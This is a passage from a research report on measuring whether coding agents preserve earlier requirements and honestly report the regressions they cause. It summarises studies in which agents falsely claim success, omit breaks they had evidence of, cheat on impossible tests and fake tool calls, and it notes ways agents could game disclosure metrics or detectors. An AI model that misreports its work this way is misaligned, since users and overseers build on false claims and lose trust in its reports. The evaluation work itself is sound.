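The recorded time covers the agent's responses and commands. It leaves out the time between an agent's message and the user's next one, when the user would read, test and think, so the amount of human attention required is unknown. Some of the work would also have been necessary after an honest report. In one case, the agent had sent its changes to the wrong copy of a project and reported the job done, and someone would have had to send them to the right copy anyway. Without a comparison group of honestly reported failures, it is unclear how much extra work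 the false claims caused.

Users also expressed dissatisfaction more often in these cases, in 40.28% of their messages compared with 17.90% in other SWE-chat sessions. Excluding the messages in which users first challenged the claim lowered the figure only to 30.71%. But the comparison sessions did not necessarily involve failing software, so some of the dissatisfaction may have been a reaction to the failure rather than the report.

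None of this includes false claims that nobody challenged. Those could do the most harm, because if a user accepts a false claim that a requirement is still met, later requests build on it.

### Claims that the final state contradicts

Advani compared an agent's claims with the final state of a simulated environment, such as an airline's booking database, rather than with the agent's records, as Yang and colleagues did. A claim can fail Advani's test even if the agent never saw any evidence against it.

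In the airline and retail tasks, nearly half of the failed runs ended in a false claim of success. Most runs succeeded, so these false claims made up about 10% of all 5,826 airline and retail runs. Across all the customer-service tasks, the rate among failed runs ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

In AppWorld, the set of everyday app tasks, agents recorded success in 75.8% of the failures that Advani analysed. This is the only part of the work that involves coding agents, and it is weak evidence about current ones because the models date from the time of GPT-4o. Advani also left out two agent designs that always recorded success when they finished, and any run in which the agent recorded nothing.

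In these AppWorld runs, false success was most common on the easiest tasks (88.2% of the analysed failures) and least common on the hardest (70.1%). This is the opposite of what we would expect if agents mostly pretended to finish work they found too difficult. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely recorded success made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure, so many may have stopped too early. METR found that cheating was concentrated in the hardest tasks, but it tested much newer models and measured a wider range of misconduct.

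### What the laboratories measure

AI companies now test for false reports themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 system cards for its Claude 5 models (documents describing how the company tested them) include a score for "false completion claims". Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them, so some overclaims in delegated work may be repeated in good faith. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours that OpenAI looks for in coding work.

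### False claims about earlier requirements

The number of false claims about requirements from earlier requests is unknown, because Yang and colleagues sort claims by type of error, not by when the user made the request. They would probably count a false report that existing behaviour was unchanged as overstated success, along with false claims about new features.

Tang and colleagues come somewhat closer to showing agents silently breaking earlier requirements. In about 1,000 episodes, or 27.56% of those with inaccurate self-reporting, the agent had also violated an explicit constraint. It reported that it had met a condition the developer had set, despite visible evidence that it hadn't. But the developer may have set that condition in the same request, so the agent did not necessarily break an earlier requirement.

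They also attribute 4.30% of all episodes to lost context, where the agent failed to carry forward an earlier constraint or decision. In some of these, the agent went back to an old interface design or deleted a file that the developer had asked it to keep. These cases are much like the regressions in this report, but they don't necessarily involve a false claim, since the agent might have reported the deletion openly.

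Complaints probably also undercount false claims about old requirements. A user who asks for JSON export will probably try it, but few would check whether the CSV export still rejects empty names, so a false claim about that could go unchallenged for weeks.

### Whether the agent had the evidence

In BOBA-Bench, agents usually could not have seen the test that exposed a regression. Cuadron and Gupta examined 1,251 requests at which an agent broke a previously passing test. In 1,111 of them (89%), the broken tests included hidden tests from an earlier request in the chain. In another 126 (10%), the broken tests came only from the original project. An agent could still have discovered the regression by writing its own test.

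In the cleo and lkml cases, the agents reported their test results accurately, and in the cleo case GPT-5.6 also disclosed two older failures elsewhere. A reader who checked these results against the agents' records would have found no errors, even though both agents had broken requirements from earlier requests.

The sample of 300 silent misses shows a similar pattern. In 184 of them, the agent claimed success after its last test run passed. In 93 of those, that run covered the project's own test suite. These agents had a reasonable basis for their claims, unlike the at least 43 whose records still showed a relevant test failing. The sample does not distinguish regressions from failures to meet the new request, so these counts do not give rates for regressions.

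*FeatureArc* followed agents as they extended one software feature over 2 to 10 stages. Each agent kept the same conversation throughout, so it had received every earlier specification. But in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error and so could not disclose it. Most of these errors were probably not regressions, since agents broke earlier behaviour in only 3.3% of the features whose new behaviour worked.

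Agents in *FeatureArc* also tended to explain away the failures they did see. In 367 stages, the agent's own last test run failed, and in 321 of those (87.5%) the agent called the failure unrelated or pre-existing. The explanation can be right, as it was in the lkml case. Even if it is wrong, an agent that includes it in its report at least tells the user that a test is failing.

A case in *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, shows how a true statement can hide a known problem. An agent found a defect but did not change the file that contained it. The three visible tests still passed, and the agent reported "All tests passing" without mentioning the defect. A hidden test later failed. *DecepEval* holds the agent responsible for omitting the defect it had found, but not for failing to disclose the result of a test it never saw.

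### Regressions and reports in the same runs

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that recorded four regressions but left them out of its final report. The benchmark asks coding agents to build or modify other agents, and some tasks require adding features to an existing product without breaking what already works. The researchers compared the coding agents' final reports with the agents' own records and found nine unsupported reports, including this one, all of which claimed completion.

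The verification explanation cannot account for this type of silent break, because the agent already had the evidence. But this single case cannot show how common such omissions are.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) also checks completion claims and hidden tests in the same runs. Its author gave four coding agents a series of connected steps. An initial check flagged 15 possible overclaims, and the author confirmed 13. In two of the 13, no hidden test passed, which is a much more obvious failure than a mostly working change that breaks one older requirement.

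No known study counts regressions and then checks, in the same runs, whether the agent disclosed each one and whether its record contained evidence of it. Regression rates and false-report rates from separate studies cannot show how often agents disclose regressions. If 35 of 100 runs contain a regression and 37 of the 100 final reports contain a false claim, anywhere from 0 to 35 runs could have both. Even in those runs, the false claim could be about something else. A report with no false claims could also leave out the regression.

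The share of regressions that agents conceal is therefore unknown, as is whether models that break less are also more honest about what they break. Most regressions in unsupervised work are probably silent in the broad sense, because agents so rarely notice them. It is less certain how often an agent has evidence of a regression and still leaves it out of its report, as the agent in *AgentSWE* did.

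## How to measure lasting requirements and honest reports together

Existing benchmarks supply most of what a combined evaluation needs. The evaluator has to keep a dated list of requirements, test the code after every edit, and compare each of the agent's reports with the test results and the agent's recorded actions.

### A dated list of requirements

For each requirement, the list gives the request that introduced it, the edit after which it first passed its tests, and the request that replaced or withdrew it, if any. The table below shows this information for the export example, including the possible fourth request to write "unknown" for missing names.

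| Requirement | Introduced | First passed | Broke | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO dates | Request 1 | Request 1 | – | – |
| Reject empty names | Request 2 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 |
| JSON export | Request 3 | Request 3 | – | – |
| Write "unknown" for missing names | Request 4 | Request 4 | – | – |

The name check counts as broken at request 3 because the user still wanted it when the agent deleted it. The evaluator stops testing for it from request 4 onwards.

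The dates of replacement should come from the user's requests, not from the developers' later code as in BOBA-Bench.

### Changing the requirements partway through

*SWE-Shift*, the October 2026 benchmark that includes the Django case, has 120 scenarios. Each starts with a real repository task and adds one update while the agent is working. It states explicitly who can authorize the update and which requirements still apply afterwards. Most updates change something around the task, such as a colleague's code or the available tools, but ten scenarios revise the goal itself.

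In one scenario, the original task is to turn off pylint's search for duplicate code when a setting is zero. The update adds that pylint must not read the files in that case, while its behaviour at other settings must stay the same. An evaluator therefore has to test the new requirement and keep testing the behaviour at other settings. GPT-5.6 Sol failed this scenario, but it also failed without the update, so the result doesn't show that the update caused the failure.

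To make that comparison, the researchers save the agent's files and history partway through a task, then continue from that point twice, once with the update and once without. They do this at nine points in each scenario. The last column below shows how often an agent that succeeded without the update also succeeded with it.

| System | Success without the update | Success with the update | Successes retained |
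|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 24.8% | 30.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0% | 18.3% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8% | 16.1% | 26.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20.5% | 8.0% | 34.6% |

Some of this loss would occur by chance, since two runs from the same point can end differently. But if the updates made no difference, we would expect GPT-6 Astra to retain at least 67% of its successes, and it retained 30%.

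These figures are not comparable with FeatureLoop's retention rates, which track individual requirements. To succeed after an update in *SWE-Shift*, an agent must meet the new requirements, preserve everything still valid and, in some scenarios, check the current state before editing. In one scikit-learn scenario, the agent's code passed the original task's tests, but the run failed because the agent had not rechecked a source and had edited more than the rules allowed. A combined evaluation should report lost behaviour separately from procedural failures like these.

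### Testing the tests, then the agent

Before any agent starts, a reference solution must satisfy all active requirements at every stage. Otherwise, the evaluator might blame an agent for failing to meet requirements that conflict.

Feng and colleagues also use their reference solutions to check the tests. The tests for a new requirement must fail on the previous stage's solution and pass on the new solution and all later ones. *SWE-Shift* also requires that the tests accept a second correct solution that behaves differently, which helps expose tests that demand one developer's choices. The tests must reject deliberately faulty repairs and a solution that ignores the update.

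After each edit, the evaluator runs the tests that the agent could see and a hidden set covering all active requirements. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) shows why both are necessary. Depending on the method, 5.6 to 18.8% of programs that passed every visible test failed a hidden one. In one set of 55 attempts, every program DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote passed the visible tests, so it made no revisions, but five failed the hidden tests.

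The hidden tests should run on a copy of the project. In an early version of one experiment, Cuadron and Gupta ran them in the agent's workspace, and the tests stayed there during later requests. The researchers then switched to grading a throwaway copy.

The evaluator also needs to store the record of the agent's actions where the agent can't change it. Smyth and colleagues cite a METR investigation that found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from one incident.

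### Comparing the report with the results

For each requirement that breaks, the evaluator reads the agent's report on the edit that broke it and decides whether the agent disclosed the break, omitted it, or falsely reported that the requirement was still met. These categories follow OverclaimBench's division into admission, omission and explicit overclaim.

Whether a report is false depends on what it claims. If an agent writes that all 41 visible tests pass, and they do, the statement is true even if a hidden test fails. The report only omits the broken requirement. Wang and colleagues apply this rule in AgentSWE, where a hidden failure alone does not count against a report about the agent's own testing. If the agent instead writes that all existing behaviour still works, it makes a false claim about every requirement it broke.

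The evaluator also needs to know whether the record contained evidence of the break before the agent wrote its report, because a false claim is an overclaim only if that evidence was already there.

Smyth and colleagues made a similar judgement about defects they planted in files. Before running any agents, they listed the lines an agent would need to see to identify each defect. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all those lines had appeared in their tools' output, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. An evaluator could likewise list in advance the outputs that would reveal a regression, such as the name of a failing test or an exported file in which a name is blank.

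Even then, an agent may overlook a line in a long output. A follow-up question can help show whether it could have reported the problem. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that agents admitted all 55 of their shortcuts when asked for a final report, although two of the models had volunteered none of their 52 beforehand. An agent may therefore have detected a problem that it left out of its report. The evaluator should save the original report first, then ask in a copy of the conversation whether each earlier requirement is still met.

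### Four rates and a worked example

Let *N* be the number of requirements that passed and were still active when the evaluator rechecked them after a later edit. Of these, *B* break. The agent discloses *D* of the breaks, omits *O* and falsely reports *F* as working, so *B* = *D* + *O* + *F*. Each requirement counts once, at its first break.

- Retention rate = (*N* − *B*) / *N*
- Disclosure rate given a break = *D* / *B*
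- Explicit false-claim rate = *F* / *B*
- Silent-break rate = (*O* + *F*) / *N*

Suppose an agent has 200 earlier requirements to preserve and breaks 20. It discloses 5 of the breaks, does not mention 6, and falsely reports that the other 9 requirements still work.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retention rate | 180 / 200 | 90% |
| Disclosure rate given a break | 5 / 20 | 25% |
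| Explicit false-claim rate | 9 / 20 | 45% |
| Silent-break rate | 15 / 200 | 7.5% |

The silent-break rate is the share of requirements that break multiplied by the share of breaks that the agent does not disclose (here, 10% × 75% = 7.5%). An agent that broke 15% of its requirements and disclosed half of the breaks would have the same rate, so the evaluator should also publish the break and disclosure rates.

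Now suppose the agent's record contained evidence of 6 of the 15 silent breaks. The other 9 are failures to detect. They are not necessarily the same 9 that the agent falsely reported as working, as this possible breakdown shows:

| Silent breaks | Evidence in the record | No evidence in the record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Falsely reported as working | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 6 | 9 | 15 |

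The verification explanation easily accounts for the 4 unreported breaks that the agent had no evidence of, since it had nothing to disclose. The incentive explanation better fits the 6 breaks that the agent had evidence of, especially the 4 it denied, although the agent may have overlooked the evidence. Neither explanation neatly fits the 5 cases where the agent had no evidence of a break but falsely claimed that the requirement still worked. The agent did not know about these breaks, but it also had no basis for its claims.

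The 25% disclosure rate may understate the agent's honesty because it includes breaks the agent could not have known about. If the record contained evidence of all 5 breaks the agent disclosed, then it disclosed 5 of the 11 breaks it had evidence for, or 45%. This second rate is fairer for comparing the honesty of agents that differ in how much they test.

Even a large evaluation may record few breaks. FeatureLoop, for example, found 73 lost requirements in 732 runs. If agents disclosed 5 of 20 breaks, the 95% confidence interval for the disclosure rate would run from about 11% to 47%, and it would be wider if several breaks came from the same mistake. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take nearly 300 independent breaks.

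### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The breakdown above describes what happened in each case, but an evaluator has to change the conditions to find out why. Three changes would be particularly useful: showing the agent its earlier tests, giving it the test results before it writes its report, and changing what it believes the grader rewards.

One group of agents would have the tests for all the project's active requirements, including earlier ones, and another group would not. If agents break requirements because they cannot see the damage, the first group should break fewer. Both groups should receive the same function names and other interface details, because Cuadron and Gupta found that visible tests also reveal those details.

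The tests should be read-only. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives agents tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero but lowered performance on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and kept agents from altering them, but agents could still cheat in other ways, such as writing special cases for the tested inputs.

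**Giving results before the report.** After the agent's last edit, the evaluator would run the full regression suite, add the output to the conversation and ask for the closing report without allowing further edits. If agents had been silent only because they lacked this information, they should now report nearly every break the suite detected. Continued omissions or denials would support the incentive explanation, provided the output was short and clear enough that the agent was unlikely to miss anything.

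A separate group would receive the same output and could make repairs. This would show how much feedback reduces breakage, separately from whether it makes reports more honest. In *SWE-Shift*, researchers told five systems that something had changed, let them look up the current state and removed the earlier conversation. The systems' main score, based mostly on succeeding both with and without the update, rose by 6 to 9 percentage points but stayed below 18%, so missing information explained only part of their difficulty.

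**Rewarding admissions.** An evaluator could adapt the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, using two copies of a model. One copy would believe that the grader rewards admitting that a requirement was broken, and the other would believe that the grader rewards only apparent completion. As in the original experiment, each copy should also believe that the developers want the opposite of what the grader rewards.

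The evaluator should mainly compare disclosure among breaks with evidence in the record. If disclosure of these breaks depends heavily on the supposed reward, that supports the incentive explanation. A reward cannot directly help an agent report a break it has not detected, but it might encourage the agent to run more tests, so the evaluator should also compare how often evidence of a break enters the record.

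Testing whether flawed measurement explains the failures requires a separate comparison. Reviewers who don't know which agent wrote the code could examine every failed test and remove those that demand something the user never requested. The evaluator could also block any edit that fails the regression suite, a common safeguard, and have human programmers carry out the same requests.

| Change | Verification explanation predicts | Incentive explanation predicts | Measurement explanation predicts |
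|---|---|---|---|
| Show earlier tests | Fewer breaks | Agents still hide some failures they see | Fewer breaks |
| Give results before the report | Nearly full disclosure | Many omissions and denials remain | Agents dispute failures, often correctly |
| Reward admissions | Little change in disclosure | Much more disclosure of known breaks | Little change in disclosure |
| Remove unfair tests | Most breaks remain | Most false reports remain | Far fewer apparent breaks |

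Showing the agent the earlier tests would not distinguish the verification explanation from the missing-safeguards part of the measurement explanation, because in both, the breakage comes from a missing check. They differ mainly on whether an agent should be able to keep earlier requirements working without one.

### Requirements without tests, and unreliable tests

Some requirements concern how the agent works rather than what the program does. For example, a user might forbid changing a certain file or using a new library. The evaluator can check these requirements from the list of changed files and the record of commands. People would have to judge whether the agent met requirements such as keeping error messages friendly, and the evaluator should report those judgements separately.

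Such rules can also be unfair if they are too broad. In another *SWE-Shift* scenario based on scikit-learn, the agent made the requested change correctly but also edited a test file, which was outside the permitted scope. Many developers would welcome an added test. An evaluator should confirm that the agent had been told about the limit before counting the edit as a broken requirement.

Flaky tests, which sometimes fail on correct code, can make a working requirement look broken. If each of the 180 working requirements in the example had a test that failed 2% of the time, one round of testing would add about 3.6 false breaks to the 20 real ones. Requiring a test to fail three times in a row before counting a break would almost eliminate these, if the failures were independent, but it could hide a real regression that appears only occasionally. The evaluator should run every test many times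 on the reference solution beforehand and repair or remove the unreliable ones.

### Stopping at the first failure or continuing

EvoCode-Bench stops at the first failure. This keeps later failures caused by the first one out of the results, but the evaluator can't see whether the agent would have noticed, repaired or admitted the broken requirement. Continuing after a failure is closer to real use, but one early mistake can affect everything that follows.

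A combined evaluation should continue after a requirement breaks and count each break at the edit where a passing test first fails. It should also run each request separately, starting from the reference solution, much as SWE-Maintain compares two starting points. ChainSWE, Peng and colleagues' benchmark of related bugs, shows why this comparison is useful. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. In one setting, 318 of 663 later failures were on bugs that the same systems could fix from correct code.

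The evaluator also needs a rule for late disclosures. If an agent breaks the name check at request 3 and first discloses it at request 5, the break was silent for two requests. The main rates should use the report for request 3, with later disclosures counted separately. Otherwise, an agent could improve its disclosure rate by disclosing a break after the user had already built on the faulty code.

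### Agents that warn about everything

An agent could keep its breaks from being counted as silent by ending every report with a warning that any existing feature may have stopped working. A statement should therefore count as disclosure only if it identifies the requirement or behaviour affected.

An agent could still avoid silent breaks by warning about every requirement by name. In the worked example, an agent that warned about all 200 would have a disclosure rate of 100% and a silent-break rate of zero, but only 10% of its warnings would be correct. The evaluator should publish the percentage of correct warnings alongside the other rates.

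Yang and colleagues propose a way to test whether a scoring method judges the work separately from the report on it. The evaluator writes three reports on the same completed work: one that overstates the result, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much. All three should get the same score for the work, but the accurate report should get the best score for honesty. In one of their cases, an agent claimed to have added tooltips in seven places but had missed one. An accurate report would keep the claim for the places the agent had updated and identify the one it had missed, while an over-hedged report would withdraw the whole claim.

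### How far to trust a model judge

Reading thousands of reports by hand would be slow, so an evaluator would probably use a language model for some of the work. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a system based on GPT-6 Astra, to find unfaithful claims. It picks out the checkable claims in a report and compares them with the record of the preceding work. Its instructions draw on the types of error the researchers had found in admitted false reports. For each claim, it gives a verdict, the relevant evidence and a reason.

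They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports that they had already labelled by hand. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Share of unfaithful claims found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
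| F1 for unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
| F1 for faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithDetector's macro-F1 was 93.06%, and its lead of 12.64 points is very unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 9.71 to 15.49). But its macro-F1 is high partly because it scored well on faithful claims, which are easier to classify. It missed about 13% of the unfaithful claims, and about 9% of the claims it flagged as unfaithful were actually faithful.

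Judges sometimes disagree about a claim because they require different amounts of proof. In one report, an agent said that installing a project's packages had created a file. The file was missing beforehand, and the installation, which normally creates it, succeeded. The human annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had not confirmed that the file existed.

The human labels may also contain errors, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that FaithDetector could make some of the same errors. They left out claims they could not settle from the records, which are probably among the hardest to judge. All the reports came from public projects, so the detector may perform differently on private ones. Agents trained with the detector might also learn to write false claims that it misses.

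In the worked example, suppose the reports contained the 9 false claims and correctly stated that the other 180 requirements worked. At the error rates above, FaithDetector would flag about 8 of the false claims and 4 of the true ones. The hidden tests would already have shown that the requirements in those 4 true claims worked, so the evaluator could exclude those claims from the count of false claims about broken requirements.

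FaithDetector could not find the 6 omissions because it checks only the claims that a report contains. To find omissions, a judge needs a list of the broken requirements and has to look for each one in the report, much as the judge in OverclaimBench received a list of unread files. Tests should produce that list rather than a model, because models performed poorly when Cuadron and Gupta asked them to tell correct code from incorrect code. People should then check a sample of the judge's decisions, including some on reports in which it found nothing wrong.
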